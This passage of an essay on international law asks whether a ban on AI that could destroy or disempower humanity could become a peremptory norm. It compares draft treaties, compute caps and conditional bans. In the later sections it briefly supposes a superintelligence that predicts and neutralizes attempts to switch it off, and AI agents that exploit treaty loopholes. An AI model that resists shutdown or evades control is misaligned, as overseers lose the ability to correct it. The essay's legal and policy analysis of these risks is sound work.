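The last step is the weakest, because an absolute ban on causing a result doesn't imply an absolute ban on risking it. The law forbids murder without exception, for example, but allows driving even though it risks killing people. A rule against deliberately exterminating humanity would be easy to defend, and existing bans on genocide and crimes against humanity already forbid much of what it would cover. But the developers of advanced AI do not intend to kill anyone, and the proposed ban concerns the chance that they will do so by mistake.

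The word "serious" is ambiguous, because a risk can be serious due to the size of the harm or its probability. Extinction is the largest possible harm to humanity, so if size alone is enough, the ban covers any system with any chance of causing it. If probability also matters, someone has to decide what probability of extinction is too high.

Two imaginary projects show why the answer matters. The first has a one in ten chance of killing all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, which amounts to 820 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). That is more than the number of people who die worldwide in thirteen years, so it is hard to imagine a benefit that would justify the project. The second has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, or about 8,200 expected deaths, and would produce a cure that saves 100,000 lives.

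A ban on anything that "could" destroy humanity forbids both projects. But if only people alive now count, the second project saves many more lives than it can be expected to lose. If future people count too, the result depends on how many lives extinction would prevent. If it would prevent 100 billion, a one in a million chance of extinction adds an expected loss of 100,000 lives, which makes the project slightly worse than doing nothing. If it would prevent only 10 billion, the project still looks worthwhile. Philosophers disagree about whether never being born is a loss in the same sense as dying, and no court could resolve that with evidence.

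Nobody knows which of the two projects a given AI system resembles. Suppose half of the experts estimate the risk at one in ten and the other half at one in a million. Giving the two groups equal weight yields a risk of about 5 percent, which is half the higher estimate. So disagreement among experts doesn't justify proceeding as if the risk were negligible. This may be the best argument for a precautionary ban.

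But this argument could justify banning almost anything that alarms a small group of experts, including research that might prevent a different catastrophe. If only one expert in a hundred gave the higher estimate, the average would still be about one in a thousand, or 8.2 million expected deaths. Someone has to decide whose estimates deserve weight, and the value of human life cannot settle that question.

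Peremptory law can involve estimates. Under the law of armed conflict, commanders must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and this is arguably one of the basic rules on the ILC's list. A peremptory rule about AI risk is therefore conceivable. But governments negotiated the standard for attacks and wrote it into a treaty. The survival argument gives a compelling reason to forbid something like the first project, but it does not establish the level of risk, between one in ten and one in a million, at which the prohibition should begin.

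### Competing interests

People alive now would die in a catastrophe, but a ban could also harm them. Some are ill and may not live to benefit from a slower, safer route to new medicines, and poor countries could lose economic growth that would save lives. A ban on every powerful general-purpose system would do much more of this harm than a ban on only the most dangerous systems, which would still let hospitals use software to read scans and researchers use narrower AI to design drugs.

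Future generations have the most to lose from extinction and nobody to speak for them. They would also inherit any benefits of the technology, so concern for them favours developing it safely, not necessarily forgoing it. A twenty-year delay would matter little to people who might live centuries from now, but a great deal to a patient with two years to live.

The hardest competing claim comes from a state that says it needs the technology to survive, perhaps because it fears that a rival will soon have AI capable of disabling its defences. Verdross's theory, which seemed to support a ban, would help that state. He argued in 1937 that a treaty is immoral if it reduces a state's army so far that the state is defenceless, and a government could say the same of a treaty that forbade it to match its rival's AI. The International Court of Justice left a similar claim about nuclear weapons unresolved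 in 1996.

A defender of the ban can reply that no state secures its own survival by risking everyone's, because its own people are among those at risk. This reply is convincing if the state can choose between a dangerous project and none, but less so if a rival is going ahead anyway, because the state may then believe it can choose only who runs the risk. Peremptory rank would settle the legal question, though not the strategic one. Under conclusion 18 of the ILC's 2022 text, a state cannot rely on excuses such as necessity to justify breaching a peremptory norm. This strictness is a reason to be careful about which rules receive that rank.

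### Who may speak for the species?

Even if protecting human survival is enough to make a ban peremptory, someone still has to decide whether a particular technology threatens it. AI researchers know most about the systems but are not elected. The leading companies have a financial interest in the answer. If governments decide, the ban again depends on what states accept. If judges decide, they have to estimate the risk themselves, which the requirement of state acceptance was meant to avoid.

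An appeal to human conscience does not remove the problem, because somebody has to interpret conscience. When the International Court of Justice did so over genocide in 1951, governments had already condemned genocide as a crime in the UN General Assembly and negotiated a convention against it. An AI ban based on conscience alone would have no comparable support.

The Holy See's position shows that someone can believe peremptory norms rest on moral truth and still want broader agreement than the ILC requires before anyone enforces one. This makes the Holy See a less natural ally of the survival view than it might seem. In 1968 it supported *jus cogens* because the concept could turn some dictates of natural law into positive law. But in 2022 it criticized the ILC for letting a majority of states prevail over a persistent objector, and asked who would decide whether the majority was "very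 large" and "representative". It wanted to reserve peremptory rank for principles that all states truly share.

### Can existing law supply the ban?

A lawyer might avoid these problems by showing that the ban already follows from rules states have accepted. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) come closest to this in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

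Their argument begins with the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. Druzin and colleagues trace the principle through treaties on climate, chemicals and biotechnology, and a trade agreement on food safety. They conclude that it is now a general principle of international law that extends to dangerous technologies.

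Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the right to life. This right requires states to protect people's lives as well as refrain from taking them, including by regulating private companies. They argue that this duty includes taking precautions when a threat is grave but uncertain, so governments could not wait for proof that AI might kill everyone before regulating it.

The legal status of precaution is less settled than this argument requires. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The article reports both statements, and also scholar Arie Trouwborst's view that in general international law the principle covers only the environment.

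Even if the argument succeeds, it produces a duty to regulate AI, not a ban on developing it. A state might meet that duty with licences, testing and emergency powers. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that AI promises benefits "too great for us to forgo its development". Governments may not suspend the right to life in an emergency, but that alone would not make the duty peremptory, because a rule against suspending a right does not prevent states from contracting out of it.

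Another idea is "digital *jus cogens*", the suggestion that certain rules for digital technology should be peremptory, but the term does not specify which rules. States might agree that no treaty can authorize mass surveillance, or weapons that choose human targets by themselves, and still accept no limit on how capable an AI system may become. These rules would restrict how governments use a technology, whereas the proposed ban would stop them from developing it.

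*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a new international crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. It distinguishes omnicide from genocide and crimes against humanity, and calls for a special convention. It argues that the proposal is urgent because emerging technologies could allow many states and private actors to cause human extinction on their own.

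The crime of omnicide would be defined by the harm the proposed ban is meant to prevent, and prosecutors could in principle charge people who attempted it. But the convention would bind only its members, and the crime's intent requirement is a greater limitation. Someone who knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone while hoping to cure cancer would probably not be guilty.

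## The view that peremptory law is the wrong instrument

Someone can fear advanced AI, support a ban on developing it, and still oppose trying to make that ban peremptory. Some critics distrust the idea of ranking the rules of international law. Others accept it but think a treaty or national laws would achieve more for the same effort.

### A few states speaking for all

The best-known attack on ranking legal rules is *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983), by the French lawyer Prosper Weil. Weil argued that international law had traditionally given all its rules equal rank, which let governments with different religions and ideologies live under the same law without agreeing on whose values were best. Peremptory norms disturb this arrangement because somebody has to decide which rules matter most.

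In theory, the international community decides which norms are peremptory. Weil thought this community was too vague to decide anything, so a "de facto oligarchy" of the most powerful or most numerous states would decide instead. *In Defence of Relative Normativity* (Tasioulas, 1996) quotes Weil's warning that under such a system "some states are more equal than others".

One of Weil's examples was the UN General Assembly's 1960 resolution on ending colonial rule. Most governments seemed to regard its provisions as peremptory, but France did not accept that they were law at all. The example is awkward for Weil because France had been a major colonial power, and it shows that a right to dissent protects strong states from everyone else as well as weak states from strong ones.

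Weil's warning could apply to an AI ban in two opposite ways. The United States and China might support a ban once their own companies were far ahead, then invoke humanity's interests to stop anyone from catching up. Or the great majority of states, which have no company able to build such systems and so would give up little, might outlaw an activity that only a handful of others could pursue.

The ILC's requirement of a representative majority partly answers this objection, since neither two powerful states nor one region could meet it alone. But the norm would still bind a dissenting minority, which was Weil's main concern.

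Tasioulas has a better answer to Weil, who believed that international law exists to help states coexist and cooperate. Tasioulas argues that states cannot achieve many vital aims unless some rules bind even those that refuse their consent, and that coexistence became more pressing once a nuclear war could wipe out humanity. Anyone who wants coexistence must therefore accept the rules needed to secure it. The argument applies easily to AI that could cause extinction, because a government that builds it puts every other country at risk.

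However, Tasioulas was defending customary rules that bind every state, not peremptory rank itself. A custom with no exemption for objectors would stop states from opting out of an AI ban, and it would not need to void conflicting treaties. But ordinary custom still exempts persistent objectors, and peremptory rank is the established way to remove that exemption.

Weil lost the wider debate. Tasioulas observes in *Prosper Weil and the Mask of Classicism* that the doctrines Weil attacked have only become more entrenched. Weil conceded that "highly respectable ethical considerations" lay behind them. Each new candidate for peremptory status still raises the question of who speaks for the international community, and an AI ban would raise it sharply.

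### A label that anyone can use

Weil also complained that nobody could tell which norms were peremptory. By the early 1980s, he could point to one writer who included the rules against terrorism and hostage-taking, another who included states' sovereignty over their natural resources, and a third who included the inviolability of diplomats. None of these is on the ILC's 2022 list.

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato took this further in 1990. In *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Jus Cogens!*, he offered an imaginary "International Oscar" to anyone who could produce an adequate theory of peremptory norms, and doubted that one was conceivable. The theory would have to explain what such a norm is for, how it arises, and how the law can later change or abolish it.

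If there are no limits on which rules can be called peremptory, calling an AI ban peremptory achieves very little. A campaigner could make that claim, and a government that wanted to build the technology could reply that its people's right to development was peremptory too.

D'Amato's challenge is somewhat weaker now than it was in 1990. The ILC has since explained how a peremptory norm arises, and Article 53 allows a later norm of the same rank to replace it, although this may be very hard in practice. The purpose of peremptory rank depends on what it would change for a state that refuses to comply. Under the ILC's test, the campaigner's claim and the government's would each fail unless its proponent could show enough acceptance by states, though the test would work less well in a close case.

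*In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence* (Ohlin, 2018) argues that peremptory norms rest on natural law, and that lawyers' refusal to admit this was essential to the idea's success. Governments that disagreed about the foundations could still support the same rules. An AI ban might benefit in the same way, since a religious government and a secular one could back it for different reasons. But they would still need to agree on what it prohibited, because a vague ban would leave each government free to decide that its own project was lawful.

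### Would a longer list be a weaker one?

Another worry is that adding to the list of peremptory norms could damage those already on it. The list may be growing. In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared that the duty not to cause irreversible damage to the climate and the global environment was peremptory. According to the newsletter *Above Every Treaty*, no international court had said so before, and three judges, including the court's president, dissented.

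Making an AI ban peremptory might do harm. If powerful states openly ignored it, other governments might conclude that they could ignore peremptory norms in general. If courts accepted it on weak evidence, a government accused of torture could argue that peremptory status had never meant much. The AI ban could also conflict with the ban on aggression, which is peremptory too. If a state bombed a foreign data centre and claimed to be enforcing the AI ban, international law would have no higher rule to decide which ban should prevail.

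The argument that adding peremptory norms weakens the existing ones is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The ban on apartheid gained recognition as peremptory after the ban on slavery did, and it would be hard to show that this weakened the ban on slavery. Governments often break the ban on torture, but they usually deny torturing anyone rather than claim a right to do it. The effect of adding norms probably depends on how strong each one is, not on how many there are. An AI ban that nearly all states accepted as non-derogable would be no weaker than the other peremptory norms. The danger is in claiming peremptory status before that acceptance exists, so the objection is mainly a reason to wait.

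Keeping the list short has a cost as well, because it preserves whatever its first compilers left out.

### Whose harms reach the list?

The lawyers Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin made that point in 1993, in *The Gender of Jus Cogens*. They argued that the usual list of peremptory norms reflects dangers that men fear from governments and neglects those that women more often face at home. For example, the standard legal definition of torture requires the involvement of a public official, so it does not normally cover a husband who beats his wife. Lawyers likewise tended to discuss the right to life as protection from killing by the state, and paid less attention to girls who died because their families fed them less than their brothers. The ILC's annex still lists the prohibition of racial discrimination but not of discrimination against women.

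A similar criticism could apply to an AI ban. AI already harms people, for example when someone uses it to make fake sexual images of a woman or when biased software rejects a job applicant. Those people might reasonably ask why governments would give the highest legal rank to a ban aimed at a possible catastrophe before dealing with the harm they have already suffered.

One answer to Charlesworth and Chinkin is that extinction would kill women too. They also wanted to expand the list of peremptory norms, not abolish it, so that it covered more of women's lives, including equality between the sexes and the right to food. Their argument is therefore a reason to ask who drafts an AI ban and what else governments are neglecting, but it does not count against adding a norm.

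Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, makes the related complaint that people argue about AI in extremes. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), he contrasts utopians, who expect everyone to win, with those who fear that AI will turn on humanity and everyone will lose. He argues that both views leave out "who gains, who loses, and who decides".

Chesterman cites a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, for which he was the principal researcher. The report found that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 were party to all the prominent international efforts to govern AI that it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none. Chesterman writes that many developing countries worry less about misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind.

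This is a fair criticism of how governments have discussed AI, but it is a weaker argument against a peremptory norm. If more than a hundred states are outside every major initiative, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members take part in even one. None of these initiatives has enough members to form the majority that the ILC requires. Advocates of a peremptory ban would have to win over many of the excluded states, which could ask for something in return.

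People who are concerned about distribution can also take the danger seriously. Chesterman ends the published version of *Silicon Sovereigns* by warning that, if nobody can rein in the technology companies, global institutions that could have helped prevent a first true AI emergency may be created too late to stop a second.

### What a ban could mean for states without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. A ban might seem entirely in their interest, since they have no such industry to close. A catastrophe that began in a Californian or Chinese laboratory would kill their people too, and they currently have almost no say in whether anyone runs the risk.

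But a ban could preserve today's inequalities. If governments prohibited only systems beyond a certain level of ability, the countries that had already reached that level would keep their data centres, engineers and profits. Other countries would go on buying AI from them. A poor country would also lose any benefits the banned systems might have brought to its farms and hospitals. And to comply, a small government might have to inspect a data centre owned by a foreign company richer than the country.

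Governments faced a comparable problem with nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy to countries that would renounce the bomb. Chesterman describes this approach as idealistic in a different way from earlier plans for international control. An AI treaty could include a similar bargain, with benefits such as cheap access to safe medical systems or help training inspectors.

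A peremptory norm can forbid conduct, but it cannot set a price, create a fund or guarantee anyone computing power. This is probably the best reason for poorer states to prefer a treaty, or at least to insist on one before accepting anything permanent.

### A treaty or national law instead

Campaigners for a ban mostly ask for a treaty. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban. Miotti's argument could support the sceptical view that peremptory rank would add little, but only if the shared interest made governments willing to sign a treaty. A government might share the interest but misjudge the danger, or fear that a rival would cheat.

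States that fear others will cheat have reason to want inspections, which require a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It also warns that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement's limits less effective. A treaty can include a procedure for updating its limits. Members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, can tighten their limits on listed chemicals by a vote that binds even those that voted against it.

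*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends separate agreements on well-defined problems, such as autonomous weapons, because governments are more likely to agree on them. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog starts from China's July 2025 proposal for an AI institution and favours one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2026, Chesterman saw no political will for anything so elaborate, and pointed out that AI is harder to define and contain than nuclear material.

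Treaties also have weaknesses. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that governments may find the necessary monitoring unacceptable and that they or their AI agents could exploit loopholes. It suggests designing AI agents to refuse instructions that would breach a specified treaty. This might help with agents that governments already use, but it would not stop a government from building a system without the restriction.

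Another option is to work with existing law. Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's top lawyer, helped found the Oxford Process, in which international lawyers publish joint statements on how the law applies to cyber operations. More than a hundred experts signed each one. Koh told Harvard Law School that the groups developing such norms "were all stalemated". The Oxford Process also plans to take up AI. In September 2026, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, by Koh and Walton, called for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Expert statements can clarify the law quickly, but the International Law Commission would not count them as acceptance by states.

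National law can act directly on companies, which peremptory norms reach only through governments. It can require licences, fine companies and imprison their managers. Chesterman thinks it is conceivable that the most powerful AI companies could meet a fate similar to that of the East India Company, whose rule Britain ended in 1858, taking over its territories and armies. But he observes that most governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. A ban in one country could also move the work to another.

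The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that includes measures against states that refuse to join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and restrictions on assets, and as a last resort "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence. Sanctions might work against a country that needed imported chips. But a treaty among members cannot authorize aggression against an outsider, so members would need a separate justification for using force, such as self-defence or approval by the UN Security Council. An outsider that the members could not pressure would remain legally free to continue development.

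A treaty and a peremptory norm can work together, though. The ban on torture is peremptory, and a separate 2002 treaty lets international inspectors visit the prisons of states that join it. An AI treaty could likewise provide the inspections, the technical limits and the benefits for poorer members, while the basic prohibition gradually gained acceptance among states outside the treaty.

Sceptics still have a good point that advocates who demand peremptory status at the start of negotiations could end up with a weaker treaty and a written record of states rejecting their claim. A government that would sign a ten-year ban might refuse if its lawyers expected the ban to become permanent and binding on everyone. It might also sign but declare that it did not regard the ban as peremptory, and under the ILC's conclusions that declaration would be evidence against peremptory status. Drafters can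 avoid this by not addressing peremptory status in the treaty. Neither the Genocide Convention nor the Convention against Torture describes its prohibition as peremptory.

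## Whether the ban can be defined, and whether it could be lifted

States cannot accept a ban as peremptory without some idea of what it prohibits. The proposed ban covers AI that "could destroy or permanently disempower humanity", which describes a danger but doesn't specify which projects a government must stop. Campaigners and researchers have suggested more definite wordings, mostly for treaties, but a peremptory norm with the same wording would bind every state.

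The other difficulty is that most people who want to prohibit superintelligence want the ban to last only until someone shows how to build it safely, and peremptory norms are very hard to change.

### Four ways to write the ban

The simplest wording forbids superintelligence outright. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI researchers drafted in November 2025, bars member states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to, "by any means". It also requires them to stop anyone else from doing so on their territory. Because nobody knows how close a given project is to superintelligence, it also forbids activities that "materially advance" toward it.

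MIRI defines superintelligence as AI so far above human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is close to what the proposed ban covers, though it leaves out AI that permanently disempowers people without killing them. The definition is also hard to apply, because a government cannot safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and MIRI's researchers admit that nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it.

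The draft therefore lets other members presume that a developer who exceeds agreed training limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Similarly, a speed limit lets police stop a dangerous driver without proving that there would have been a crash. Members could detect breaches using satellites, chip sales records, whistleblower reports, and inspections at 24 hours' notice.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 adds conditions for ending the ban. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). About 68,000 people had signed it by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026).

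An introductory note, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is based on ability rather than danger, so it would cover a harmless superintelligence but miss a narrower system good only at designing pathogens.

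The Statement is an appeal to the public and to governments, so it doesn't list states that must obey it or name a body to judge the two conditions. The words "not lifted before" set only a minimum, so even if scientists and the public both came to agree, the ban would stand until someone lifted it. Other states could look for breaches as they would under a flat ban, but they would also have to assess scientific and public opinion. A government accused of breaking the ban could produce a letter from 500 scientists and claim that there was now a scientific consensus.

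An earlier proposal set a limit on training computation, which can be measured without judging a system's intelligence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any system trained with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would be legal but regulated. The draft also prohibited human-level AI and superintelligence by name, so the cap supplemented an outright ban.

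A cap is the easiest of these rules to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. They think that data centres with 100,000 such chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. Finding fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult.

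But a cap goes out of date quickly. MIRI cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a system that needs 10^24 operations today will need about 3.3 × 10^23 next year and only 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen H100 chips can perform in about a week.

Miotti expected this and provided for a review at least once a year. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed 10^24 operations. Miotti's draft banned developing, possessing or using such systems, so it would have outlawed models that anyone could already download. In 2025, MIRI nevertheless proposed the same figure for new training, with a separate limit on modifying older models. A peremptory norm containing that number would have been out of date before most governments had discussed it.

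A different approach would leave the technology legal but require states to prevent humanity from losing control of it. Chesterman describes the control problem as the question of whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than they are. A duty to prevent loss of control would cover gradual disempowerment better than a ban on superintelligence would, because the systems involved might not be superintelligent.

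It is less clear what would breach this duty. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. If the same were true of AI, there would be no breach until a catastrophe had occurred, when it would be too late to do much about it. States could instead define the duty as one to take adequate precautions, which a government could breach before any accident. Other states would then need to know what happens inside its laboratories, and the meaning of "adequate" would change with each generation of models. Chesterman also doubts that a "kill switch" would work against a superintelligence, which might predict and neutralize any attempt to restrain it.

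| Wording | Whom it binds as drafted | What breaches it | How another state could tell | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on superintelligence (2025 draft agreement) | Member states, which must also stop private developers | Developing or deploying superintelligence, trying to, or permitting work that materially advances toward it | Inspections, chip records, satellites and whistleblowers, but no safe test of the system itself | The ban lasts, but the list of forbidden steps needs regular updates |
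| Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support (2025 Statement) | Nobody, since it is an appeal | Developing superintelligence before both conditions hold | The same methods, plus a judgement about scientific and public opinion | Slowly, though disputes would grow as evidence of safety improved |
| Cap on training computation (2023 draft treaty) | Member states, for civilian and military systems | Developing, possessing or using a system above 10^24 operations | Counting chips, monitoring power use and inspecting data centres | Within a few years unless members keep lowering it |
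| Duty to prevent loss of human control | Whichever states accept it | Losing control, or failing to take adequate precautions | With difficulty before an accident, by comparing precautions with common standards | The duty lasts, but adequate precautions change constantly |

A numerical threshold is easy to check but soon becomes obsolete, while a description of the danger lasts longer but is hard to apply to a particular project. Chesterman similarly notes that a law prohibiting "thinking machines" could not easily define in computational terms how close to a human mind is too close. None of the eight norms on the ILC's list contains a number, and a rule that needs revising every year is poorly suited to peremptory status, which makes revision very hard. A flat ban would suit that status better, but only people who want the ban to be permanent should favour giving it that status.

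### Why a peremptory ban would be hard to lift

Only a later norm of the same rank can modify a peremptory norm. This rule suits the ban on slavery, because nobody expects slavery to become acceptable, but many supporters of an AI ban hope that safe development will one day be possible.

MIRI's draft has no end date, though its title refers only to the "premature" creation of superintelligence. MIRI's researchers suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) and a globally monitored development project. Under Miotti's draft, an international agency could lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely.

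Suppose a flat ban became peremptory in 2035 and researchers had found a reliable way to control a superintelligence by 2050. If thirty governments then signed a treaty to build one using that method, the treaty would still be void. Before they could make a valid treaty, a very large and representative majority of states would have to accept a new peremptory norm in place of the old one.

To abolish the ban, states would have to replace it with a permission to build superintelligence that was itself a peremptory norm. Neighbouring states might then be unable to make a valid treaty keeping their region free of the technology. States could avoid this by instead narrowing the ban to superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

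Ordinary customary rules often change because some states break them and others come to accept the new behaviour. In *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (2011), Green argues that peremptory status would leave the law on the use of force "frozen in time". Any new rule would begin as a breach of the existing norm, so it would probably fail before it had enough support. For example, Green thought that custom probably did not yet allow self-defence against a terrorist group with no state behind it, even though most states had accepted the American-led action in Afghanistan in 2001.

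Breaking a ban on dangerous AI development in order to change it would be reckless, since the first breach might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. States would have to agree on the change before anyone acted on it.

### Making the condition part of the ban

The best answer is to write the safety condition into the norm from the start, so that states don't have to modify it later. The ban on force already works this way. A country that fights off an invasion does not break the ban or set it aside by agreement, because the ban never covered self-defence. Similarly, a norm could forbid states to develop superintelligence without proven means of controlling it. A project that had such means would fall outside the ban.

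*Derogation and the scope of the jus cogens norm* (Johnston, 2018) defends this account of the ban on force. Some lawyers use "derogation" only for agreements to contract out of a rule, but Johnston argues that it covers any rule making the forbidden conduct lawful. A peremptory norm allows no derogation, so on this account any apparent exception must be a limit on what the norm covers. On either meaning, states would need to include the safety condition when they accepted the AI ban. If some of them tried to add it later by an ordinary treaty, they would be derogating from the norm.

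The ban's wording would determine whether it could expire. A ban that applied only until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe would end for everyone at once, including developers who ignored the scientists' methods. A ban on developing superintelligence without proven means of control would never expire. It would apply to each project separately, just as states have to justify each use of force separately, so a government that developed superintelligence without such means in 2060 would still be in breach.

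The condition also has to be one that the builders cannot meet just by agreeing with each other. If the United States and China could make a joint project lawful by certifying it as safe, they would in effect be contracting out of the ban. Self-defence doesn't have this weakness because it depends on whether an armed attack has happened, so two allies cannot gain a right to invade a third country by jointly declaring that it attacked them.

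### Does the comparison with self-defence work?

Using self-defence as a model assumes that the ban on force makes sense as a peremptory norm. Green thinks lawyers have accepted this too readily, but does not conclude that the ban lacks peremptory status.

Green considers the possible versions of the norm. A ban on all force cannot be peremptory, because it would void the North Atlantic Treaty, whose members promise to help defend each other. The entire law on force cannot be peremptory either, because it includes minor rules, such as the requirement to report self-defence to the UN Security Council. Failing to report does not in itself make self-defence unlawful.

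That leaves selecting the essential rules and combining them. Green's attempt is a long sentence that draws on four articles of the UN Charter and on custom. Governments disagree about whether a state may strike first when an attack seems imminent, and Green's sentence still doesn't settle this. Green asks whether a norm can exist when its scope is so contested.

Johnston (2021) offers a shorter version, in which the peremptory norm, if there is one, prohibits non-consensual force unless the force is validly authorized under the Charter or is lawful self-defence. Johnston leaves it to ordinary rules to define what is lawful, so the norm does not have to include them. This answers the complaint about length, but the disputes remain unresolved, now as disputes about what "lawful" means.

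A definition that leaves some cases in dispute may be good enough if the central cases are clear. States accepted the ban on aggression long before they agreed on a definition of aggression, and disagreement about first strikes does not make a war of conquest lawful.

A conditional AI ban could also be stated in one sentence, but the meaning of "proven" would be at least as contentious as that of "lawful". Scientific consensus might require agreement from 70 percent of researchers or from 95 percent, and someone would have to decide who counted as a researcher. Public support might mean a referendum in every country, or a global poll in which India and China made up more than a third of the total.

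One advantage of an AI ban is that hardly anyone could plausibly claim the condition is met today. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. States could therefore accept the ban while its application is still clear. The hard cases would come later, when the evidence of safety was good but incomplete and developers had a lot of money at stake.

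The comparison with self-defence is weakest on timing. Other governments can judge a claim of self-defence after the fighting has begun, and then condemn the state or help its victim. If a state wrongly claims that a superintelligence is safe, there may be nobody left to condemn that state. An AI ban therefore needs someone to judge such claims in advance.

### Who would decide that the condition had been met?

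If each state decided for itself whether a project was safe, the ban would restrain only the governments that were already cautious. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could probably find experts willing to call its project safe.

MIRI's draft gives the decision to an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and its amendments take effect without a vote by the other members, which may only recommend changes. A dissatisfied member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable.

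No state can withdraw from a peremptory norm. If the Council's approval counted as meeting the condition, two governments could release themselves from a rule that the international community as a whole had made. Either government could also keep the ban in place for everyone by refusing to agree.

Miotti's agency would have a conflict of interest, because it would research powerful AI systems and then decide whether it could build them safely. After ten years of expensive work on one system, its staff might not judge impartially whether that system was dangerous.

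The UN Security Council is the closest existing model because it already authorizes exceptions to the ban on the use of force. But each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction.

It would be more legitimate to have an independent scientific panel report on the evidence and then require a very large and representative majority of states to approve in a vote. But states would need about the same majority to replace the norm, so building the condition into the ban would save less effort than it seems to. It would still give states an agreed procedure and a definite question to vote on.

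A high threshold would guard against mistaken approval, but it would also let a group of states block a safe system to win unrelated concessions.

### A peremptory core with the details in a treaty

States could also keep the peremptory prohibition short and leave the details to a treaty. Johnston's account of the ban on force supports this arrangement. In that account, the ordinary rules on self-defence affect what the peremptory norm covers but are not peremptory themselves.

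This would solve the problem of routine revision. If better algorithms made a cap of 10^24 operations too high, treaty members could lower it to 10^23 without changing the peremptory norm. MIRI's draft already makes details easier to change than purposes. The head of its technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. The same body could exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A right to leave the treaty would not weaken the norm either, just as the right to withdraw from the Genocide Convention does not free states from the ban on genocide.

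However, the treaty could not fully determine what the core means. If its members alone decided which systems were dangerous, they could raise the cap to fit their own project, and the peremptory norm would never constrain them. The core needs enough independent meaning to void any treaty that permitted a plainly uncontrollable superintelligence.

States outside the treaty would cause the opposite problem, because the core would bind them but the caps and inspections would not. Suppose a non-member trained a model with 10^27 operations and refused inspections. Treaty members would presume it was trying to build superintelligence. The non-member could reply that it had never agreed to that presumption and that its model was harmless. Its critics would then have to show that the model could destroy humanity, which nobody can safely test. They could cite the treaty's limits as evidence of what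 careful governments considered safe, and that argument would strengthen as more states joined.

A peremptory core would probably work best if it covered only conduct that nearly every government would recognize as reckless, such as knowingly building superintelligence without any reliable means of controlling it. This is narrower than the proposed ban and would not cover a developer who created superintelligence by accident. To prevent such accidents, MIRI's draft also forbids earlier steps, which only the treaty could deal with. But governments could accept this core now without having to predict which computing limit or safety test would be right in 2050.

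## How the bans on aggression and genocide gained peremptory rank

The bans on aggression and genocide both became peremptory in stages. Governments first condemned the conduct in a treaty or resolution, the rule then became binding even on states that had not joined any such treaty, and lawyers and judges later recognized that no agreement could override it. The ban on aggression became peremptory before governments could agree on what aggression was. The definition of genocide came first, in 1948, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) first called the ban on genocide peremptory in 2006.

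### Aggression

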